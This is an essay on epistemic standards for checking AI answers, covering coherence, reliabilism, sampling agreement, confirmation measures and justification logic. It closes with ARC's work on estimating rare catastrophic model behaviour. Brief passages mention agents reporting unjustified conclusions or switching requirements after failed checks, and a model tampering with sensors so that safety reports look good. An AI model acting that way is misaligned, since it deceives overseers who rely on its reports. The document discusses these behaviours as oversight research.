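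It is hard to say what makes a starting point acceptable. Certainty isn't enough, since people can be certain for bad reasons. Goldman mentions someone so dazzled by the presidency that even the most damaging Watergate evidence could not make him doubt Nixon's word. Nor is it enough that a belief is guaranteed to be true. Goldman also describes Humperdink, who learns from a fraudulent logic teacher that any "or" statement with at least 40 parts is very probably true. Humperdink applies this rule to a statement whose seventh part is "I exist", without noticing that this part alone makes the whole statement true. His belief cannot be false while he holds it, but the rule gives him no good reason to hold it.

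Foundationalists can answer that these cases refute particular definitions of a starting point but don't show that no starting points exist. That answer is enough for a checker, since a bridge authority can list the documents it accepts without a general theory of foundations. But if an accepted report contains a misprint, every reply that copies the misprint will pass.

### Whether the claims hang together

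In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour tried to explain justification without foundational beliefs. He held that a system of beliefs is justified as a whole if it is coherent enough, and that individual beliefs are justified by belonging to such a system rather than by a line of inference from one belief to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists his criteria for coherence. A system must be logically consistent. It is more coherent if its beliefs are probabilistically consistent and connected by many strong inferences, and less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies.

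According to the encyclopedia, BonJour said little about how to weigh these criteria when they conflict, and larger systems tend to contain more connections simply because of their size. A checker who counted connections would therefore favour long replies. It would be better to divide the number of connections by the number of claims.

A coherentist checker looks for contradictions in the reply, compares it with other information and asks the system the same question in different words. The standard objection is that a set of claims can be coherent without having any connection to the world. An AI could invent a bridge inspection with a date, an engineer's name and a table of measurements that all agree. It could invent a second, equally coherent inspection that gives a different weight limit. BonJour replied that a justified system must give a special role to beliefs that arise spontaneously,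 as perceptual beliefs do. This connects the system to the world, but it makes the theory resemble a weak form of foundationalism. BonJour later moved away from coherentism.

A consistency check can miss many of a language model's errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, so a checker knows it has made an error without doing the arithmetic. If the model accepts only the false claim, the check misses the error because the answers are consistent. The study looked at false claims that two models both accepted, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. Contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of these shared errors in the models' written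 answers, and the check missed the rest. Training a model to be consistent can make its remaining errors harder to detect, because they no longer show up as contradictions.

Coherence seems to be stronger evidence when the claims come from separate sources. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946 that when several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable, since witnesses who were wrong would be unlikely to tell the same false story. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone speaks, and each witness asserts it 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One report raises the chance to 25%, and two independent reports raise it to 50%.

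BonJour thought that agreement among reports could support a claim even if each report alone gave it no support. Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 showed that it could not. If each witness asserts the claim 20% of the time whether or not it is true, a claim that starts with a 10% chance of being true stays at 10% however many witnesses agree. The proof assumes that the reports are independent of one another, given whether the claim is true. Under that assumption, agreement can add support only if the sources already have some credibility individually.

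### The impossibility results

A more modest hope remains, that among sets of claims from equally credible sources, the more coherent set is more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued against this in 1994. In a simplified version of their argument, one source says that Tweety is a bird and another says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until a third source says that Tweety is a penguin. The larger set is more coherent, but all three claims can't be more likely to be true than the first two alone. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that a fair comparison must take into account that three sources made the reports. They gave an example in which doing so made the larger, more coherent set more probable.

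Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that the hope fails even so. They imposed conditions that favour coherence:

- The sources are individually credible.
- Each report depends only on whether its own claim is true.
- All the sources are equally reliable.
- The two sets have the same prior probability of being entirely true, meaning the probability before anyone reports.

They also assumed that a measure of coherence depends only on the prior probabilities of the claims and their combinations.

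This made-up case has the same structure as their proof. Replies A and B each contain three claims, each from a separate source.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that all three claims are true | 10% | 10% |
| Prior probability that exactly one is false | 30% | 10% |
| Prior probability that exactly two are false | 0% | 80% |
| Prior probability that all three are false | 60% | 0% |
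| Probability that all are true, if sources assert truths 10 times as readily as falsehoods | 77% | 85% |
| Probability that all are true, if sources assert truths twice as readily as falsehoods | 31% | 29% |

The fifth row comes from multiplying each prior probability by one tenth for every false claim, then finding the share that belongs to the case with no false claims. For Reply A this is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.60 × 0.001), or about 0.77. The last row uses one half instead of one tenth.

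Reply B is more likely to be entirely true when the sources are good, and Reply A is when they are weak. But a measure of coherence depends only on the first four rows, so it must rank the replies the same way in both cases. Ranking either reply higher is therefore wrong in one case, and a tie is wrong in both because the replies' probabilities always differ.

Olsson's 2005 theorem concerns a simpler case, in which two witnesses assert the same thing. He held fixed the initial probability that a witness is reliable and let the prior probability of the claim vary. He showed that for any coherence measure whose score for this pair of reports varies with the assignment of probabilities, there are two assignments and a level of reliability for which the more coherent case is the less probable one.

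Some philosophers reject the conditions. Huemer now thinks the usual definition of independence is wrong, and Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that the theorems have a narrower bearing on knowledge than people have supposed. Others accept the results but deny that they make coherence useless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Staffan Angere found that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent of two sets is usually the more probable. A checker can therefore treat coherence as a fallible sign of truth. Incoherence is a stronger sign of error, since contradictory claims cannot all be true.

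### The track record of the process

Goldman proposed reliabilism after noticing that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation lead to error much of the time, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Reasoning can't be expected to produce truths from false premises, so he required only that it usually produce true conclusions from true premises, and that the premises themselves be justified.

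This explains several of the earlier examples. Jane is justified in believing that there is a tree, even when she is hallucinating, because vision is usually right. Kim's belief that her husband is unharmed is unjustified because wishing is a poor guide to the truth. Striking out shared digits is a bad method because it fails on most fractions.

A reliabilist checker only needs to find out how often the AI is right about load limits, and need not read its reasons. But the record of single steps can mislead. If each of 20 steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all 20 are right only about 36% of the time. In a note, Goldman conceded that his rules would still count the final belief as justified. He replied that the rules describe the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without considering such chains.

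BonJour's best-known objection to reliabilism concerns a man called Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence either way about whether such a power exists or whether he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but from Norman's own point of view it is a hunch. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, takes the case to show that reliability is not sufficient for justification.

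Goldman had already added a condition to handle a similar case. Jones's parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that almost all his memories of being seven are mistaken, but he continues to believe the memories. They are reliable, yet he should have taken the warning into account. Goldman therefore required that the person have no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief, such as considering evidence they already had. A reliabilist can say that Norman, too, should have noticed that he had no ordinary way of knowing where the President was. This reply is persuasive for an adult who knows how people usually learn such things, but less so for someone who has never had reason to doubt a hunch.

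Someone who trusts an AI system without knowing anything about its record is in Norman's position. But a user who has seen good test results for similar questions has evidence that the system is reliable, and an evidentialist can accept this as a reason to believe the answer. The two theories disagree mainly about users who lack this evidence.

A second objection is that justification doesn't require reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* traces it to Descartes' story of a demon who gives someone experiences and apparent memories indistinguishable from normal ones. The victim's perceptual beliefs are nearly all false, so the process behind them is unreliable. But the victim has the same experiences as an ordinary person and responds to them in the same way, so it seems odd to say that only the ordinary person is justified. Goldman later distinguished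 two senses of justification. The victim is justified in the weak sense but not in the strong sense, which is the one that knowledge requires and that reliabilism is about.

In an AI version, someone replaces the inspection reports in a database with forgeries, and the system reads them correctly and gives a wrong limit. The reply fits the system's evidence as well as before, but the system is now unreliable on questions about these bridges. A driver needs to know that, but a developer looking for the fault also needs to know that the reasoning was sound, since retraining the model would not repair the database.

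### Which record counts

Reliabilists also have to say which process produced a belief. When someone recognises a friend across a street, the process could be described as vision, vision at dusk, or vision at dusk through a dirty window, and each has a different success rate. Goldman saw that a process described narrowly enough would occur only once, and would then be either completely reliable or completely unreliable. Conee and Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had no principled way to choose a description, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem.

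The problem is acute in language models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed the results of 53 people who ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in 2025, on two sets of hard questions. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was right for 52% of graduate-level science questions and 36% of competition mathematics problems. Prompts that asked for a chain of thought raised these figures to 58% and 44%. In a separate test on 48 of the science questions, changing the order of the answer options lowered the model's accuracy from 50% to 29%, though chance could have a large effect in a sample that small.

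A single reply from this model therefore has several records, because it is a reply from GPT-4.1 mini, a reply to a science question, a reply to a prompt that asks for reasoning, and a reply to a question with its options in a certain order. Goldman suggested that the relevant processes should accept beliefs with any content. That would rule out a separate record for each subject, even though a model's record on each subject is one of the most useful things to know about it.

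A checker can reasonably use the narrowest group of similar questions that still contains enough cases, since even a perfect score on ten questions is weak evidence. This compromise doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because somebody still has to decide which differences between questions matter.

### Reliabilism applied to AI

Some philosophers of science defend a version of reliabilism for opaque computer systems, which Durán (2025) calls computational reliabilism in *Beyond transparency*. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. The person doesn't need to know how the algorithm works. Three kinds of indicators give grounds for calling an algorithm reliable: its technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and its acceptance by a competent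 community. Trust in microscopes similarly rests on the laws of optics, skilled use and the judgement of other scientists.

Durán argues that a good score is not enough to justify believing a classifier's verdicts. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a classifier on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán denies that anyone was justified in believing its verdicts, because nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal from facial features alone. The conclusion is surely right, but it weakens Durán's claim to be judging by reliability. It rests on background scientific knowledge, which an evidentialist would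 call evidence against the verdicts. The generality problem also arises, since success on one collection of photographs is weak evidence of success on other faces.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) applies computational reliabilism to generative models in science, whose errors scientists can neither eliminate nor trace. It prefers this theory to the simple advice to observe a model's track record. Alvarado (2024) is more doubtful in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*. One challenge is to explain how the theory's indicators transfer their support to an output. Another is that an instrument's reliability may depend on internal features that the theory tries to do without. A third is that opacity can hide errors.

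Other critics want reasons as well as a track record of reliability. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that knowledge requires reliability but holds that people also need reflective access to what makes a belief likely to be true. It argues that without such access, one cannot explain how human knowledge accumulates. This argument has some force when people want to extend or correct an answer, because a track record alone gives them nothing to build on. The lack of reasons matters less to a haulier who only needs to know whether to cross the bridge.

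A system's overall reliability also doesn't establish that a single answer is reliable. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) calls for conditions on relying on a particular output, because failures are uneven and depend on context. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a "reliance certificate", which places an individual recommendation in one of four categories of warrant after four tiers of tests on the model's behaviour. The same recommendation can fall into different categories when it comes from different models, much as reliabilism holds that the same true belief can be justified in one person and not in another.

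### Agreement among repeated samples

When no record exists for questions like the one at hand, a checker can ask the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Suppose that each of five samples is right 60% of the time and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If five samples are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If the samples are fully correlated, so that all five are right or all five are wrong, the majority is right only 60% of the time and the last four samples add nothing.

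Voting can reduce accuracy, because it helps on questions a model usually gets right and hurts on questions it usually gets wrong. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model is right 90% of the time on each easy question and 30% of the time on each hard one. Its average accuracy is still 60%. But at least three of five samples will be right about 99% of the time on the easy questions and 16% on the hard ones, which averages to about 58%.

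Ding measured the effect with 50 samples per question. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on 77% of the science questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, but it was about as accurate. For every model and prompt tested, answers with more agreement were more often right, but the relationship was weak. In a smaller check on 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model released in 2026, was wrong on 36% of the questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed. Some of the answer keys may be faulty, which would make these error rates too high.

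Using several models instead of one should make errors more independent, but the gain is often small. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how one sentence bears on another, using the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ),

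where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. When the judges were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

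Other recent work supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of results and 60% on another, well above chance. More accurate pairs of models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

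Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote among models cannot be right on a question that every model gets wrong. All 67 models in the study failed on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, whereas a standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that a checker who knows how often pairs of models fail together may underestimate how often all of them do.

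Even when developers succeed in making errors less correlated, they may not reduce shared errors much. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, they are both wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but this can be as high as 5%. Gorbett and colleagues used each model's internal activity to estimate which claims it accepted, and compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families. With one method, pairs from different families had a lower correlation (0.26 against 0.36) but shared errors on 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors than pairs from the same family.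 The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much as their diversity.

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because when two samples give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong. A checker can use repeated sampling to find replies that need a closer look, and treat agreement as weak support for the rest. The table compares this test with the four standards.

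| Standard | What the checker inspects | Failure that goes unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentialism | How well all the available evidence supports the answer | Misleading evidence, such as a forged report |
| Foundationalism | Whether each step leads back to an accepted starting point | An error in the starting point, such as a misprint |
| Coherentism | Whether the claims agree with and support one another | A consistent set of false claims |
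| Agreement among samples | How many samples or models give the same answer | An error that the samples or models share |
| Reliabilism | How often the same process is right on similar questions | A bad argument from a system with a good record |

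## Writing the standard as a formula

Evidentialism and coherentism both rely on support, which neither defines. Some philosophers define it with probabilities. Logicians have written a calculus of reasons, and a group of AI safety researchers is looking for a program that can weigh mathematical arguments that fall short of proof. Each approach replaces a vague word with a calculation, but someone has to judge the inputs.

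### Support as a rise in probability

In Bayesian confirmation theory, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H | E) > P(H). Here P(H) is the probability of H before the evidence comes in, and P(H | E) is its probability given the evidence.

Suppose a patient with a 1% chance of having a rare disease tests positive for it (evidence A). The test is positive for 88% of people who have the disease and 8% of people who don't. Of 10,000 such patients, 88 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 792 of the 9,900 without it. So 88 of the 880 positive results are correct, and the patient's chance of having the disease rises to 10%. A second patient has a 50% chance of having a different disease. The test for that disease is positive for 90% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't, so a positive result (evidence B) raises the chance to 90%.

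Both results support the diagnosis, but common measures of support rank them differently. In the table, p is the probability before the evidence and q the probability after it.

| Measure | Formula | A (1% to 10%) | B (50% to 90%) | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | q − p | 0.09 | 0.40 | B |
| Ratio | q ÷ p | 10 | 1.8 | A |
| Odds ratio | q/(1 − q) ÷ p/(1 − p) | 11 | 9 | A |

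These three measures always give the same ranking to two pieces of evidence for the same claim, because p is the same for both and the evidence with the higher q ranks higher on every measure. A checker can therefore use any of the three to compare arguments for one conclusion, but has to choose among them when marking arguments on different questions, because the rankings can then differ.

The odds ratio seems the best choice for that purpose. The ratio of probabilities is only 2 for a conclusive proof of a claim that starts at 50%, well below the 10 for a medical test that leaves the diagnosis probably wrong. The difference in probabilities is only 0.01 for a conclusive proof of a claim that starts at 99%. The odds ratio is infinite for both proofs. For the medical test, it equals the rate of positive results among the ill divided by the rate among the healthy (88 ÷ 8 = 11), so it doesn't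 depend on how common the disease is.

But philosophers have used many measures, and many of their arguments about evidence depend on which one they adopt (Fitelson 1999, *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*). Broessel (2013) considered more measures in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* and found that none makes all the important arguments valid. Anyone who picks a measure therefore has to give up some argument that philosophers have found convincing.

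A measure of support also doesn't determine when a checker should accept a claim. Evidence A strongly supports the diagnosis on two of the measures, yet the patient is still 90% likely to be healthy. If the checker instead accepts any claim whose probability is above some threshold, such as 99%, it can accept claims that can't all be true. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, for each ticket, it would accept the claim that the ticket will lose, even though one must win.

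In the medical example, the probabilities come from counting patients. Nobody can count cases to find the probability that an energy shock caused a particular rise in inflation. An economist can give a personal estimate, but two graders may then start from different figures. A checker could ask the language model for its confidence, but *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models' confidence does not respond to evidence as probability theory requires. The models were confident and accurate when they received true evidence, but inconsistent when the evidence conflicted. Irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy, although it should leave a probability unchanged.

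Mathematics poses a different difficulty. Probability theory assigns every logical truth a probability of 1, so a correct proof can't raise the probability of its theorem and, by this definition, doesn't support it.

### A logic of reasons

The logician Sergei Artemov developed justification logic in the 1990s from a logic of mathematical proofs, and Melvin Fitting later gave it its standard mathematical models. Older logics of knowledge represented what a person knows but not why, and they treated people as knowing every consequence of what they know. Artemov (2008) observed in *The Logic of Justification* that, on that assumption, anyone who knew the rules of chess would know whether White has a winning strategy.

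Justification logic has formulas of the form t:X, which means "t is a justification for X". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) gives these principles:

- **Application.** If s justifies "if F then G", and t justifies F, then the combination s·t justifies G.
- **Sum.** If s justifies F, then s + t justifies F too, whatever t is.
- **Factivity.** If t justifies F, then F is true. Logicians include this principle for mathematical proofs but can leave it out for weaker reasons.

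The bridge example needs only application. Let L mean that the limit is 40 tonnes, W that the lorry weighs 32 tonnes, and M that the lorry may cross. An arrow means "if … then".

1. r:L. The inspection report justifies L.
2. w:W. A weighbridge ticket justifies W.
3. k:(L → (W → M)). The traffic rules and some arithmetic justify the claim that if L is true, then if W is true, M is true.
4. (k·r):(W → M), by application to lines 3 and 1.
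5. ((k·r)·w):M, by application to lines 4 and 2.

The term in the last line records everything the conclusion depends on. If the bridge authority withdraws the report, a program can find every conclusion whose term contains r. The older logics did not allow this because they had no symbol for the report.

Let n be the page that lowers the limit to 30 tonnes during repairs. By the sum rule, r + n still justifies the claim that the limit is 40 tonnes. The rule suits mathematical proofs, because adding pages to a correct proof can't make its theorem false. But new information often cancels ordinary evidence, which probability theory allows for and basic justification logic doesn't. Some versions of the logic omit the sum rule, but that doesn't by itself let n cancel r.

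Application has a related weakness, which is that in justification logic a conclusion has the same status after twenty steps as after one. If "F" and "if F then G" each have a probability of 95%, the probability of G may be as low as 90%, and it can fall further with each additional step.

### Lucky beliefs in the logic

Artemov uses the logic to analyse Gettier's case of Smith, Jones and the ten coins. J means that Jones will get the job, and S that Smith will. C means that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, and D that Smith has. Smith has evidence x for J and evidence y for C. Artemov writes the conclusion, that the man who will get the job has ten coins, as (J → C) and (S → D).

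Artemov found that this conclusion doesn't follow from what Smith has evidence for. His evidence leaves open the possibility that both men get the job and that Smith has no coins, in which case S → D is false. Smith also needs a reason, z, for believing that if Jones gets the job, Smith does not. With this added, the argument works:

1. (z·x):(not S), by application.
2. In this logic an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "not S" implies S → D. If p justifies that step, (p·(z·x)):(S → D).
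3. C implies J → C in any case. If c justifies that step, (c·y):(J → C).
4. Combining lines 2 and 3 gives a justification for the whole conclusion.

Readers of the story supply z without noticing, because they assume there is only one job. The derivation also shows where luck comes in. Smith gets the job, so the conclusion is true because of S → D, but his justification for S → D contains x, his evidence for something false. A program could search for such terms and so apply Harman's ban on inferring from falsehoods mechanically, but only if someone first told it that J is false.

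The search would not catch the case of the driver and the barn fronts. In a variant from Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke, the real barn is red and none of the fakes are. Many people judge that the driver then knows there is a red barn, but that he could not know there is a barn from its shape alone. The older logics have only one symbol for what the driver knows, so knowing that there is a red barn implies knowing that there is a barn, which appears to contradict the judgement about the shape. Justification logic separates the reasons. If u is the barn-like appearance, v is the driver's reason for believing there is a red barn, and a justifies the step from "red barn" to "barn", then a·v is a justification for "barn" that differs from u. The driver can know there is a barn through a·v without knowing it through u. But the formulas treat u and v alike, and the verdict that only v gives knowledge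 comes from the person telling the story.

The encyclopedia also analyses an example from Russell. A man correctly believes that the late Prime Minister's name began with B, but only because he thinks it was Balfour, when it was Campbell-Bannerman. Call his reason w and a good reason r. Since r is good, the name did begin with B. It follows trivially that if w justifies this claim, the claim is true, so the bad reason appears to satisfy factivity. To expose w, the logician drops the assumption that anyone has r and shows that the truth of the claim no longer follows from w. A marker who knows from the answer key that 16/64 is 1/4 faces the same problem, because any argument for 1/4 reaches a true conclusion.

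### Rules for an AI's evidence

Justification logic takes some statements of the form "t is a justification for F" as given and derives what follows from them. It doesn't explain what makes t a justification for F, so an application to AI needs another source for those statements.

Šekrst, in *Unjustified untrue "beliefs"*, proposes using the logic to check language models' replies. A program would split a reply into claims, turn each claim into a question, search the web for the answer, and label the justification according to its source:

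- t1 for highly credible sources such as scientific journals
- t2 for reliable sources that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia
- t3 for reputable news outlets
- t4 for social media
- t5 for unverified websites, blogs and forums

The program could store well-supported claims and use application to derive others without a new search. Šekrst warns against factivity because it would make any claim with a justification true, including one posted on social media.

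The proposal comes with sample code but no test results. The code ranks a page by its web address, so a separate step must decide whether the page supports the claim. Šekrst suggests that two t2 sources together might count for nearly as much as a t1 source. The sum rule doesn't imply this, since it guarantees only that a claim remains justified when someone adds evidence. If two websites copied the same error, citing both would give the claim no more support than citing one.

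In other systems, people or models write down in advance what justifies each conclusion. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes an AI agent that reviews records such as reports of software vulnerabilities. In the paper's example, a report is ready for investigation if it has a description and either a link to a published advisory or both a severity rating and a curator-reviewed advisory. The system fixes these combinations before the agent starts, so the agent can't switch to more convenient requirements after a check fails. A separate program records the result of each check and blocks a conclusion unless one of its combinations is complete.

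On 480 tasks, an agent that could read the requirements still reported unjustified conclusions 26.7% of the time, while PRIME reported none. Only blocking unjustified conclusions made the agent settle for weak ones, which scored an average of 30.1 out of 100. Directing it to combinations that were still possible raised the score to 45.5, and running the remaining checks automatically raised it to 59.2, the highest score the records allowed. Khosravi and Huo write that "Authorization is not truth," and the system will still approve a false conclusion if the requirements are wrong or a check returns the wrong result.

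*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) combines a similar record of evidence with the proof checker Lean to answer questions about tables. Its guarantee does not cover the translation of the question into formal language, the rules for interpreting the table, or corrupted data that passes the system's checks.

### Estimates from incomplete arguments

Mathematicians often have good reason to believe something before they can prove it. Probability theory can't represent such reasons, and justification logic doesn't measure their strength. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, has tried to formalise them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the common habit of treating two quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are related.

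For example, someone might estimate how many pairs of primes below one million differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes in this range, so a number picked at random has about a 7.85% chance of being prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, the chance that both are prime would be 7.85% squared, or about 0.616%, which gives about 6,162 pairs. But n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd. Leaving out the even numbers halves the candidates to 500,000 and doubles each one's chance of being prime to 15.7%, which gives 12,324 pairs.

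The estimate also needs a correction for divisibility by 3. For two independent numbers, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 is 4/9. For n and n + 2 it is only 1/3, so the estimate falls by a quarter. Similar corrections apply for 5, 7 and larger primes.

| Relationships taken into account | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 6,162 |
| Multiples of 2 | 12,324 |
| Multiples of 2 and 3 | 9,243 |
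| Multiples of 2, 3 and 5 | 8,665 |
| Multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,425 |
| Multiples of every prime | 8,136 |

The true number is 8,169, so the last estimate is off by less than half a percent. The first correction relied on a true observation, yet it more than doubled the error. Someone who wanted a high figure could stop after that correction without having said anything false.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, to do such reasoning. It would take a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments and return an estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) discusses properties that it should have. One is linearity, which means that the estimate for a sum equals the sum of the estimates. The estimated number of pairs below half a million and the estimated number above it should therefore add up to the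 estimated total. The estimator should also respect proofs, so if it is given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, it shouldn't return a negative estimate.

The 2024 paper adds that the estimator should not be able to predict its own errors easily. If it could easily predict from the argument about even numbers that 12,324 was probably too high, it should already have returned a lower figure. This requirement limits how far an arguer can mislead the estimator by leaving things out, but only where the omission is easy to predict.

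These properties narrow the search for an estimator, but in 2022 the main open problem was still to find one that accepts the intuitively good uses of the presumption and rejects spurious ones. Fermat's equation x³ + y³ = z³ shows how badly the presumption can fail. There are about N³ ways to choose three whole numbers up to N, and x³ + y³ − z³ has roughly a 1 in N³ chance of being zero if it behaves like a random number of its size. This predicts about the same number of new solutions each time N doubles, and therefore infinitely many in total. In fact, there are no solutions in positive whole numbers. A good estimator may give the wrong answer at first, but it must correct its estimate when given the proof.

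### Why a coincidence might need an explanation

The Alignment Research Center links this work to a paper by the mathematician Timothy Gowers on why mathematicians think some unproved statements are probably true. Gowers proposed that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, e to the power π√163 differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth, and number theorists can explain why.

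Eric Neyman of ARC turned this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025). These circuits turn each string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits, and no two inputs give the same output. Neyman asked when a circuit has no input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. If n is 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, and each output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending the same way. A random circuit should therefore produce about 1,024 such outputs. If the outputs were independent, the chance of none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁰.

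The no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions. For every circuit with the rare property, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, while for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice explains the coincidence but doesn't have to be a proof, because the program may also accept some circuits that lack the property.

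If the conjecture is true, a checker could recognise an explanation for any circuit that has this property, even when no short proof exists. ARC hopes for something similar in neural networks, because a network that never misbehaves is also very unlike a random one. But the conjecture is only that the advice exists, and finding it could be extremely hard.

### Explaining what a network does

A network's average behaviour is a precisely defined quantity, so an estimator could in principle estimate it from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan optionally includes a tool to determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". For example, a plant's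 safety report might look good because the plant is safe or because the model has tampered with the sensors.

The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on random inputs. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that ARC made outperforming this method its goal in 2025. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe once would take about 10¹⁸ random runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability from a few million runs and multiply the results.

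The presumption of independence could lead to a serious underestimate in this example. If the three conditions share a cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a method that reasons from a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Jacob Hilton suggests that the principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. We could then measure the value of an understanding of a network by how much it improves the estimate.

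The usual score for an estimate is its average squared error, which works poorly for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero scores very well. For an event with probability one in a million, the squared error of guessing zero is 10⁻¹². Sampling has an average squared error of about 10⁻⁶ divided by the number of runs, so it needs more than a million runs to beat a guess that requires no computation.

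In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reported a method that outperforms sampling for one class of networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to every number in the result. One common function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input follows the standard normal distribution, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 340,000 draws to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.001.

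The method, called cumulant propagation, does this kind of calculation layer by layer. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution, starting with its mean and variance. In a wide layer, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its input is close to normally distributed and a few cumulants describe it well. ARC has also developed fairly general methods for estimating averages of random products that are competitive with sampling.

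These results are the best evidence so far that reasoning from a network's weights can replace running it, but they concern networks with random weights. Training creates relationships among the weights that make a network useful but also make the presumption of independence less safe. The 2026 paper conjectures that a method that reasons from the weights can match any other procedure if it also has the history of how training selected those weights. This claim, which the paper acknowledges is bold, implies that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

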